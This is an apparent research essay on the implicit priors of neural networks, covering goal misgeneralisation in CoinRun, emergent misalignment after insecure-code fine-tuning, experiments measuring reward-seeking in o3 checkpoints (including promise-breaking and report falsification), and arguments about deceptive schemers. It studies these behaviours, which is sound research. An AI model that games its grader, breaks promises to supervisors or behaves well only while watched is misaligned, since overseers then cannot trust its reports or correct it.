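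One dataset had 3,600 training examples about fictional celebrities. For some of them the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", and the model had to pick the right name given the description. It was almost always right when the whole dataset was in its input, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, because it had learned which names came after descriptions in training and chose one of those instead. Anyone who understood the sentences would have known that they can be read in both directions.

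The other results were less extreme:

- On 100 comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", in-context learning was better at the reversed comparison, but by a smaller margin.
- On 69 syllogisms, fine-tuning did better than chance and in-context learning did much better still.
- On 2,200 short documents about 110 renamed kinds of animals and objects, fine-tuning managed some reversals, perhaps because related facts supported them. In-context learning still had a moderate lead overall, but hardly any on categories about which the documents gave only one fact.

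Given the same facts, the model answers questions differently after fine-tuning than it does in context when the facts do not state the answers. By the definition used here, it therefore has two implicit priors, one for learning in context and one for learning through its weights. For reversals and syllogisms, the in-context prior is closer to what a careful person would believe. Lampinen and colleagues used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning by having a model write out what follows from the facts and adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then often did better than in-context learning.

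The advantage of in-context learning seems to depend on the material being familiar. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, in-context performance fell considerably. On some tests, including syllogisms, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse in context than after fine-tuning.

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning and in-context learning to teach 18 open models meaningless artificial languages from up to 1,024 example strings. They then checked whether the models gave grammatical strings a higher probability than slightly altered ones. Fine-tuning generally worked better on the language the models had studied, and the two methods did equally well on related languages. The two methods produced similar string probabilities while a model had only partly learned a language, but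 these diverged as it improved. In-context results also changed with the symbols used to write the language, while fine-tuning results largely did not. A prior learned from human text is apparently most useful for the kinds of things people write about.

### A better prior inside the network

So far a learned prior has looked like an advantage. In a companion to the essay on learning the prior, Christiano argued that it could also be a danger. The argument concerns universal priors, which are broad enough to cover every computable alternative. A prior P is universal if, for every computable prior Q, there is a positive constant c such that

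P(x) > c Q(x)

for all data x. As with Solomonoff induction, this limits the excess log loss, here to less than log₂(1/c) bits. With enough data all universal priors reach the same conclusions, but with limited data the guarantee is of little use if c is very small.

A universal prior can fit the data directly, with a program that describes the world, or indirectly, with a program that sets up a better prior and then uses it. Christiano's example is a programming language in which every character has to be written ten times in a row. A program that would normally take 1,000 characters takes 10,000 in this language. But if an interpreter for a normal language would normally take 200 characters, it takes 2,000 here, and the program that runs on it takes 1,000, for a total of 3,000. The indirect program is shorter, so the prior gives it much more weight.

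Christiano thinks the same would happen with any prior that amounts to drawing a random program, even in a good language. An intelligent reasoner could improve on such a prior before seeing any data, for example by considering only worlds that explain why the reasoner exists and in which its actions matter. If describing the reasoner takes fewer bits than its better prior saves, the reasoner will dominate the posterior. He expects something similar in neural networks, which are also very broad learners.

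Christiano argues that the simplest good reasoners of this kind would be goal-directed, and that many different goals would give them a reason to predict well while someone checks the predictions. A reasoner that wants to be accurate and one that is accurate for some other purpose would therefore fit the training data equally well. The second might behave very differently, even catastrophically, once nobody can check its answers. Christiano also worries that a poor prior may do more harm on some questions than on others. An AI system with simple goals may never need to answer the hard ones, which would give it an advantage over a system that tries to do what people want.

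The coin experiments support the first part of this argument, because gradient descent has its own implicit prior but produced networks that update from a different one. The experiments don't support the part about motives, since a network can apply (k + 1)/(n + 2) without having goals. Whether a learned prior comes with goals probably depends on how much planning good predictions require.

Christiano was unsure how serious these problems are in practice, but he called them "huge obstructions from a theoretical perspective" and thought there was a reasonable chance they would matter. The proposed remedy is to give the outer system a prior good enough that no reasoner inside it could predictably do better.

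One commenter doubted that even the right prior would achieve this. The laws of physics may be simple, but specifying where and when we live takes many more bits, so an indirect explanation could still be shorter. Others objected to an aside in which Christiano called it absurd to infer that the world is the dream of a rational agent. One thought that people reject such ideas because they sound crazy, and that a prior favouring simplicity would still imply that most people like us live in simulations. Christiano replied that he was calling this particular argument absurd, not the hypothesis, and that it is unclear whether most people like us are in simulations under a realistic way of weighting them.

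## When does the implicit prior lead to behaviour nobody wanted?

The implicit prior leads to unwanted behaviour when the training data fit both the rule developers intended and another rule, the prior favours the other rule, and the model is later given inputs on which the two rules differ. This has happened with image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models. Researchers disagree about whether it will also give future AI systems deceptive goals, largely because they make different assumptions about which goals the prior favours.

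### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Developers usually choose a model by its score on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well but behave differently in use.

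One of their illustrations is a simple epidemic model. Early on, each infected person infects β others a day and recovers at rate γ, so infections grow at rate β − γ. Early case counts therefore determine the difference between the two rates but not the rates themselves. If β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak. If β is 0.5 and γ is 0.3, early growth is the same but the peak is only about 9%. A fitting algorithm settles on whichever pair matching the data is nearest its starting values, and more data from the first weeks hardly helps.

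D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in large networks. They trained sets of models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The models had similar accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on corrupted photographs and, for networks that read eye scans, on scans from a type of camera missing from the training data. In these cases the implicit prior spread its probability over several rules, and each training run drew one of them.

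### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but they used these skills for the wrong purpose. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

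"Collect the coin" and "get to the end" earn the same reward on every training level, so these levels, like the photographs of huskies on snow, provide no evidence for one rule over the other. A preference for running right is also easy to learn, because moving right helps from the first step of every level, while the coin matters only at the end.

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the share of coins collected can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of new levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference could reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept going past it.

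Slightly more varied training solves the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level also went for coins placed elsewhere in the level. This training distinguishes the two rules because an agent that heads straight for the end misses some coins. But a developer has to think of the unintended rule, or vary the training widely enough to exclude it by luck.

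### Bad code and broad misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The training examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a general one, "be harmful", and the model had partly learned the general one. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

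One explanation is that fine-tuning changes the probabilities the model implicitly assigns to different kinds of writer when it produces an answer. Suppose generally malicious writers are twenty times as common in the pretraining text as writers who are harmful only in code. If both kinds are equally likely to write the insecure code in the fine-tuning examples, those examples leave the ratio at twenty to one but make a helpful writer very unlikely. If the examples instead show a teacher requesting the code, a helpful writer could also have written it and so remains plausible.

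*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* later produced the effect with other narrow datasets, in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. The resulting models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work. Training only a single rank-1 adapter, which is the product of one column and one row added to one weight matrix, was enough. Such a small change probably makes use of something the model learned in pretraining, since it can hardly contain a detailed account of how to misbehave on every topic.

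### Why the general solution may be easier to learn

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the general solution with a narrow one in 2026, and argued that training reaches general misalignment more easily. Solutions can be compared by their efficiency and stability. Efficiency is how well a solution fits the training data for a given size of change to the weights. Stability is how little the fit worsens when random noise is added to that change. Both relate to priors discussed earlier, since an efficient solution has a small norm and a stable one lies in a wide region of low loss.

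A model with two weights shows how fine-tuning can favour the general solution. Suppose fine-tuning has to raise the harmfulness of medical advice from 0 to 10. Each medical question activates a general "giving advice" feature with a strength of 3 and a "medicine" feature with a strength of 1. The weight change with the smallest norm is (3, 1), since 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. A financial question activates only the "giving advice" feature, also with a strength of 3, so the harmfulness of financial advice rises to 9, even though no training example was about money.

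The narrow solution, (0, 10), leaves financial advice unchanged but has a norm of 10. It is also less stable, because if random noise amounts to 10% of the size of each solution, the average squared error is ten times as large for the narrow one. To get the narrow solution, a developer would have to add good financial advice to the training data or penalise changes on other topics.

Here the model learns the general solution because pretraining made the shared feature strong. The relevant prior therefore combines the preference for small changes with the features the model already has. A different pretrained model might generalize more narrowly from the same bad advice.

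### How far the misalignment spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that misalignment spreads from the training data to similar prompts and weakens as prompts become less similar, rather than coming from a general switch to an "evil persona". To test this, they fine-tuned six open models on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, in twelve combinations of model and dataset. They then gave the models 822 prompts from real chatbot users, all of which could plausibly get a harmful answer, and had GPT-5.4 score how harmful the answers were.

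Each prompt produces a pattern of internal activity in the original model, before any of this training. The prompt's distance from the training data is how far that pattern points away from the average pattern for the training prompts. After the training, closer prompts got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The correlation was close to zero for the original models.

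This correlation makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues first averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation between prompts, and reported the network layer that gave the best result. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, so open-endedness might explain part of the pattern, though it does not explain the results for insecure code.

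The same bad medical advice also caused much less misalignment when it appeared as a function to complete than when it appeared as an answer to a question. Across all the models and datasets in this experiment, the code format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. A careful reader would learn the same thing about the writer from either format, so the network's prior differs from a person's in its sensitivity to format.

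Li and colleagues also tested whether every misaligned model contains the same internal direction of misalignment. In the open model Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model instead raised the rate to 15.28%.

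Finally, they compared fine-tuning on insecure code with two ways of making a model misbehave through its prompt:

| Source of the misbehaviour | Average correlation with distance | Correlation in Olmo | Average harmfulness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.745 | −0.645 | 27.68 |
| An instruction to be evil | −0.082 | −0.663 | 49.94 |
| Eight examples of evil answers | +0.429 | +0.773 | 17.46 |

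On average, only fine-tuning produces the expected pattern. But in Olmo, instructing the model to be evil produces it just as strongly, so the pattern does not reliably separate the two causes. Misalignment could also fade with distance even if fine-tuning had produced a persona, because the persona could be more active on some prompts than others.

The distance account is compatible with a preference for the general solution. In the model with two weights, training on medical questions raises the harmfulness score of any other question in proportion to how much its features overlap with theirs. A question that activates the advice feature with a strength of 1 instead of 3 gets a score of 3 instead of 9. Misalignment then spreads like the effect of an observation through the kernel of a Gaussian process. The distance results are evidence against a single rule that applies equally everywhere.

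Neither account explains how much small changes in wording matter. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question, its average harmfulness could vary by more than 50 points, and distance did not predict this variation. A direction they fitted to the models' earlier answers predicted it better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, mostly because the good and bad answers differed in length. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again. The original realignment training had apparently taught the model something about answer length, another unintended rule that fits the data.

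### Models that try to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to do what they want behaves the same as a reward-seeker, which tries to get a high score. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means getting a high score through unintended actions. A model that decides not to cheat because the grader would probably notice is seeking reward but not hacking it.

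In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two motives by changing what models believe about their graders. They fine-tuned a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one version, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the model cannot simply copy behaviour it has read about.

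The researchers then gave both versions of the model ordinary programming tasks. If R is the share of answers with double quotation marks, the measure of reward-seeking is

logit R(grader prefers double) − logit R(grader prefers single),

where logit R is the natural logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive number means that the model follows the grader. Giving the leadership the opposite preference is essential. In early tests, models that read about only one authority assumed that the others agreed with it, so a model that wanted to please its users might also have followed the grader.

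Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one each to please the grader, the user and the leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to training too weak to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader.

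They then applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions favoured the grader more strongly over users, the leadership and a fictional EU law. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two. Comparisons that did not involve the grader changed much less.

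The same thing happened in a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the task only by using it. The researchers taught some copies of the model that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and taught others the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
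|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so its honesty in the other condition seems to have depended on a belief about the grader. In a second task, which tempts the model to falsify reports, the gap was also small for the early version and large for the late one.

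Training models to cheat also strengthened the tendency. On one coding choice, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to hack its rewards shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji applied the method to Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers, and did not find the effect. The unmodified Kimi K2.5 also showed very little of it. The effect may require longer or more varied reinforcement learning, or a model that knows more about how developers train models.

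These results do not show by themselves that the implicit prior favours reward-seeking. If graders sometimes reward the wrong thing, a reward-seeker gets more reward than an honest model, so training would select it even if the prior favoured honesty. The prior determines which motive the model learns only to the extent that both get the same reward.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

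*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes this division explicit. How likely a pattern of thought is to survive training depends on how strongly training selects it and on an implicit prior over such patterns, much as a posterior depends on a likelihood and a prior. A standard equation from evolutionary biology, the replicator equation, illustrates the idea. If a share p of a model's attempts shows some trait, then

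dp/dt = ηp(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀),

where R₁ is the average reward with the trait, R₀ is the average reward without it, and η sets the speed of learning. If the two rewards are equal, p does not change, however long training lasts. If they differ, the odds p/(1 − p) grow or shrink exponentially. A rare trait spreads slowly at first because p is small, so a trait that never appears cannot spread at all.

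Training across many environments can favour a strategy that works in all of them, such as finding out what the grader checks, over a trick that works in only one. Suppose the trick starts with a weight of 1/10 and the general strategy with 1/10,000, and each batch of training multiplies the weight of every successful strategy by ten. After six batches in one environment, both weights have grown a millionfold, so the trick is still ahead by a factor of 1,000. If the six batches come from six different environments, each with its own trick, each trick grows only tenfold, to a weight of 1, while the general strategy still grows a millionfold, to 100.

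Apollo Research's Teun van der Weij and colleagues, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, formalise such pressures in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, splits the change in how common a trait is into contributions from different training pressures. They tested it on several reinforcement learning systems. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, and that reward-seeking will be one of these strategies in future models.

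An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to a similar hypothesis. In the model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate, however low its prior probability. The boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* emphasises the starting point instead. In its toy model, traits that are already common get reinforced more often and so become more common. Developers might therefore influence the outcome most easily before reinforcement learning begins.

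However, variety does not favour reward-seeking over good intentions. "Do what the user wants" also works in every environment where the grader rewards it. In the example with six environments, it would also grow a millionfold, so if it started ahead of reward-seeking, it would stay ahead. Varied training mainly removes narrow tricks, and which general strategy replaces them depends on the prior and on how often the graders are wrong. Likewise, more varied levels helped in CoinRun because they separated the two goals, not simply because there were more kinds of level.

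### Counting deceptive goals

A reward-seeker cares about its score. A schemer has a different long-term goal and behaves well in training only because doing so helps it keep that goal or gain influence later. Christiano's worry that a network could contain a reasoner with its own goals is closely related. Good behaviour in training can't settle whether a network is a schemer, because a schemer behaves well there by definition, so the dispute is almost entirely about the implicit prior.

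Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised this possibility in 2019 under the name of deceptive alignment, and Joe Carlsmith examined the arguments for it at length in a 2023 report. One of them is a counting argument. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Almost any long-term goal would give an AI system a reason to behave well in training, but only a few goals are the ones developers intended. On this argument, if training produces a goal that fits the data, the system is probably a schemer, meaning that it behaves well in training to serve some other goal.

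The strict version of this argument assumes a prior that is roughly uniform over goals. If 1,000 deceptive goals and one intended goal all fit the data and are equally probable, the chance of a schemer is 99.9%. Carlsmith put more weight on a looser version, in which the chance of a schemer is high enough to worry about because there are many ways to be a schemer and we don't know which motives training selects.

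Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They argue that a parallel argument would show that neural networks cannot generalise. Nearly all the functions that fit a set of labelled images give random-looking answers for other images, yet networks trained on such a set do well on new ones. A uniform prior over functions is thus badly wrong for networks, and Belrose and Pope see no better reason to assume a uniform prior over goals. They also doubt that a network has a separate place for a goal that training could fill with one of many candidates. They see goals as a way of describing patterns of behaviour.

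Hubinger replied that the argument should count settings of the weights, or programs, rather than functions. Since simple functions take up more of weight space, this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. This answers the objection, but defenders of the argument now need evidence that deceptive networks fill more of weight space than honest ones, which a long list of possible goals does not provide.

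The objection is also limited. Networks' ability to generalise to new images from the same source shows that the prior favours rules that work on such images, but it is much weaker evidence about behaviour under conditions that never occurred in training. The CoinRun agent generalised very well to new levels of the familiar kind and still pursued the wrong goal. However, that goal was simple and closely tied to what had earned reward, rather than a random choice from a huge set.

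### Are deceptive goals simpler?

A second argument that training could produce schemers is based on simplicity. The intended goal may be complicated, because human wishes are hard to specify. A schemer can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, and can work out from it that good behaviour in training is useful. If the implicit prior favours short descriptions, it might therefore favour a schemer.

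This argument works only if the bits saved on the goal exceed the bits added by the extra reasoning. Suppose a network needs 20 bits to specify a motive of doing what its developers want, on top of the knowledge it has anyway, and there are 1,000 possible schemers. Under a prior that assigns probability 2⁻ⁿ to a description of n bits, schemers that take 40 bits each are together about a thousandth as probable as the intended motive. At 30 bits each, they are together about as probable as the intended motive, and at 25 bits they are about 31 times as probable. Ten extra bits of description per schemer are therefore enough to cancel a thousandfold advantage in number.

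Nobody knows how many bits a simpler goal would save. A capable model has to represent what people want in order to predict text, so specifying a goal by pointing to that representation may take few bits. The savings from a simpler goal may therefore be small, and Carlsmith thought they probably were. The relevant measure of simplicity is also uncertain. What matters is how easily a particular network learns a motive, which can differ from the length of a program. This also depends on the optimiser. For example, networks trained with Muon and SGD relied on the same misleading pixel to different degrees.

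Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a bias towards simple overall goals may favour reward-seekers more than schemers. Both have a single aim that applies in every context, but a schemer also needs to compute whether behaving well still serves its long-term goal. In training the answer is always yes, so this computation never changes the model's behaviour and might gradually disappear. The argument assumes that training removes unused computation. Weight decay does push in that direction, but a capable model may need the same planning ability for its ordinary work, in which case little of it would be unused.

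The experiments on o3 cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by whether a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader, which covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it as a means to something else. Both would break the promise if they believed that the grader rewarded doing so. Their behaviour would differ only if they believed that no grader could affect them any longer.

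## Can a network be trained with a better prior?

Researchers can give a network a better prior if they can write that prior down and generate examples from it. This has worked well for small artificial languages but has helped only a little with English. Christiano's more ambitious proposal is to take the prior from people's judgements about what is plausible. Nobody seems to have tested the full proposal. Its main difficulty is that a network may learn more from its data than any text could convey to a person.

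### Searching for a text that explains the data

Christiano's proposal is for cases where the dataset D is too large for anyone to study. A computer searches for a background text Z, perhaps a few pages long, that people can read instead of D. The best text is the one that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over every example (x, y) in D. Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the text before they see the data. The other term, f(y | x, Z), is the probability that people would give to the answer y for the case x if they took the text as true.

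The procedure has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various texts are, and a network learns to predict their judgements. They can compare two texts instead of giving probabilities.
2. People take a text as true and judge how likely an answer is for one example at a time. The network f learns to predict these judgements too.
3. The search uses both networks to score texts on all of D. As it reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of those as well, so that the networks' training keeps up with the search.
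4. People read the winning text and use it to answer a random sample of the new questions, D*. A final network learns to predict their answers and handles the remaining questions.

No network has to generalise from D to D*. People do that, with the help of what the search has found in D.

If Z states a single hypothesis, the winning text is the most probable one under Bayes' rule. Christiano also wanted Z to express uncertainty, for example by stating that the average number of people each patient infects is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 3. Prior(Z) then becomes a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the beliefs in Z and people's prior. Beth Barnes worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI and renamed it imitative generalisation. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Barnes (2021) points out that with the KL penalty, the procedure matches a correct Bayesian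 update on all of D.

### Three texts about huskies

For the husky photographs, the two terms favor different descriptions. Suppose people give a prior of 1 in 100 to the text "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf", and 1 in a million to "a picture shows a husky if its lower half is mostly white". But the white-pixel rule is easier to apply. People who follow it give the label "husky" a probability of 0.99 for each husky on snow, while people who follow the description of the dog give it only 0.9, because other breeds also look like wolves.

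The description starts 9.2 units of log probability ahead, but its lead shrinks by about 0.095 units with each photograph, so the white-half rule overtakes it after 97 photographs. The prior penalty is fixed, so even a small advantage in fit per photograph eventually outweighs it.

A careful person would think of another text: "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and the photographers took every husky in this collection on snow". Suppose this text has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and predicts the labels as well as the white-half rule does. The table shows each text's total score (higher is better).

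| Text | 10 photographs | 100 photographs | 1,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a wolf | −5.7 | −15.1 | −110.0 |
| White lower half | −13.9 | −14.8 | −23.9 |
| Looks like a wolf, photographed on snow | −9.3 | −10.2 | −19.3 |

The longer text ranks above the white-half rule however many photographs there are. It also includes an instruction to ignore the snow when labelling huskies from other sources. But it can be chosen only if the search finds it. If the search considers only the other two texts, a good human prior just increases the number of photographs it takes for the wrong answer to be chosen.

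### Using an annotated network as the text

Some knowledge is hard to put into words. Barnes says it is probably much easier to teach someone dog breeds with examples than with written descriptions, and a text explaining how proteins fold might be of little use to anyone. Barnes therefore suggests that Z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The search would adjust the weights and the notes together. People would run the network on a new photograph and use the notes to interpret the result.

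The notes could be wrong. A circuit that detects snow would fit the training data just as well if its note called it a husky detector. Barnes hopes the prior would catch such errors. People would find the note implausible if they saw that the circuit could trigger the label "husky" with no contribution from ears, tail or coat. This requires people to understand the network well enough to notice the problem.

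In imitative generalisation, a text scores well only if people who use it predict the data well, so it has to contain the information that produces the predictions. A simpler method might be to train a network to make predictions and explain them, and to penalise explanations that sound suspicious, but nothing would make those explanations match the reasoning behind the predictions.

Barnes described the idea as a research proposal rather than an algorithm, and reported no experiments. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* tested a related method on small problems such as the number game. A language model proposes rules in English, and a program weighs each rule by how well it fits the examples and by a prior estimated from people's answers. The researchers had to translate the rules into Python, because English is often ambiguous, and they needed costly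 models to generate the proposals. A computer applies the rules, so the experiment doesn't test whether people could use a text that summarises data they have never seen.

### Searching, competing and judging a library

The search is difficult because text, unlike weights, can't be adjusted in small steps along a gradient. Even changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Christiano suggested having people propose texts, training a model to imitate their proposals, and searching within that model's internal representation, where small steps are possible.

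Finding Z may also be harder than fitting a network directly to D, and f has to learn how people would answer given many different texts. Even if both steps worked, the answers would be no better than those of someone who had read a few pages of notes. Someone who had practised on D for years would probably do better, and a network trained directly on D might too.

To go beyond this, Christiano suggested letting Z grow to the size of a library, which people would need help to use. In amplification, AI assistants answer parts of a question for a person. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and cite the relevant passages, and a person judges between them.

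This may work for prediction, because a few passages are enough to identify one dog. Judging the plausibility of the whole library is harder. If it makes 1,000 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000. Real claims depend on one another, and a person who reads a few at a time can miss those dependencies.

A four-sided die shows the problem. The claims "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 2 or 3" each have a probability of ½, and any two of them are both true with probability ¼, but all three cannot be true together. If the last claim is instead "the roll is 1 or 4", these probabilities stay the same, but all three claims are true whenever the roll is 1. Someone who checked only single claims and pairs couldn't tell whether all three can be true together, and a dishonest debater could exploit this.

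Dividing the library into independent topics might not help either. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that a neural network generating the text may be able to turn a sentence about huskies into one about tomatoes through many small changes. Each sentence would be closely related to its neighbours, so there would be no clear place to divide the claims. Irving and colleagues looked for a weaker assumption that would let people judge the whole from small parts, but they didn't find a complete solution.

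About a year after the original essay, Christiano was less optimistic about compressing a huge library into a model. An ordinary network's weights already summarise D, so a competitive Z would need to hold about as much information as they do. He expected that Z would have to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network", and doubted that people could easily reason about such an object. Irving also thought this was likely.

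If they are right, learning the prior becomes largely a problem of interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. Barnes compares imitative generalisation with Microscope AI, a proposal to train a network, study what it has learned and use that knowledge without running the network. Imitative generalisation would search directly for something people can understand, while Microscope AI would try to extract it after training.

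Some safety concerns would remain even with a good Z. The final network only has to imitate people, but it might behave differently if it could tell that training had ended.

### Giving a network a prior over languages

A less ambitious approach is to start with a prior that researchers can write as a program. McCoy and Griffiths did this for language learning in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They started from a Bayesian model by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi that learns formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" allows AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on.

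McCoy and Griffiths wrote a similar prior, which builds rules from a few basic operations and gives more probability to rules that use fewer of them. They drew 25,000 languages from this prior and used them for meta-learning, which trains a network (here an LSTM) to learn new tasks quickly. For each language, the procedure copies the network, trains the copy on 10 to 200 strings and tests it on other strings from the same language. It then adjusts the original network's weights so that a copy trained the same way would do better. The method worked less well with transformers, and ordinary pretraining on the same languages did much worse than meta-learning.

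The meta-trained network was tested on 56 languages that were not used in its meta-training, with between 1 and 10,000 example strings. It needed about as many examples as the Bayesian model to do equally well, while a standard network needed about ten times as many. It also learned each language in at most two and a half minutes, compared with up to seven days for the Bayesian model.

The researchers then trained both kinds of network on English. They used 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, far too much for the Bayesian model. The gains in perplexity, where lower is better, were much smaller:

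| English training data | Hidden units per layer | Standard network | Meta-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 8.5 million words | 1,024 | 19.75 | 19.67 |
| Half | 1,024 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| One thirty-second | 64 | 57.4 | 51.2 |

With half the data, the improvement is equivalent to adding about 14% more text, judging by how much the standard network gained from the other half. The better prior therefore reduced the data needed roughly tenfold for artificial languages but only slightly for English. Bowers (2025) argues in *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* that the simulations do not support the claim that such networks learn English rapidly, which is consistent with these figures.

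The new prior had clearer effects on sentences that resembled the artificial languages. The meta-trained network was usually better with several nested phrases, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". Without such items, its advantage on one set of plausible sentences was only 0.1 percentage points (73.3% correct compared with 73.2%). This is what we would expect if the prior helps mainly with the patterns it was designed to include.

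*Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) applied the same method to learning concepts from a few examples. Lake and colleagues trained a network to imitate a Bayesian model of the number game. They suggest distilling rival Bayesian models into networks, giving each network the same further training, and comparing the results to find out which prior best explains human behaviour. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) instead learns a prior over weights from a collection of datasets, for cases where researchers have no prior beliefs to write down.

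### Did the network learn the intended prior?

A network can do well on new languages without having acquired a preference for simple ones. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, tested for such a preference with 5,000 formal languages of varying complexity. Some networks saw mostly simple languages during meta-learning and others mostly complex ones. If meta-learning had transferred the distribution of languages as a prior, the networks that saw complex languages should have generalised worse, but the two groups did equally well.

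A single language could even replace all 5,000. One language that worked contains strings such as abc, aabbcc and aaabbbccc, where the three letters appear equally often. A Bayesian whose prior put all its probability on this language could never learn another one. Goodale and colleagues think the network instead learned to count, which is useful for many languages. GRUs, a related kind of network that cannot learn to count in the same way, gained nothing from the same meta-learning, which supports this explanation. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not look inside the networks for a counter.

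*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that the method only changes the starting weights. Training then minimises the usual loss, with no term for a prior. McCoy and Griffiths stopped this training after 6 passes through the data when there were 10 example strings, and after 15 passes when there were 100. When Well and colleagues trained for longer, the network overfitted on all 56 languages, most visibly on those with many possible strings.

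Well and colleagues also criticise the test, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. On a language of As followed by equally many Bs, the network got a perfect score after 1,000 examples, the longest of which had 16 As. They then checked whether it correctly predicted the end of each string. It did for strings with up to 38 As but not for longer ones, and training on 100,000 examples raised the limit only to 45. The Bayesian model had learned the exact rule and would be right for any length.

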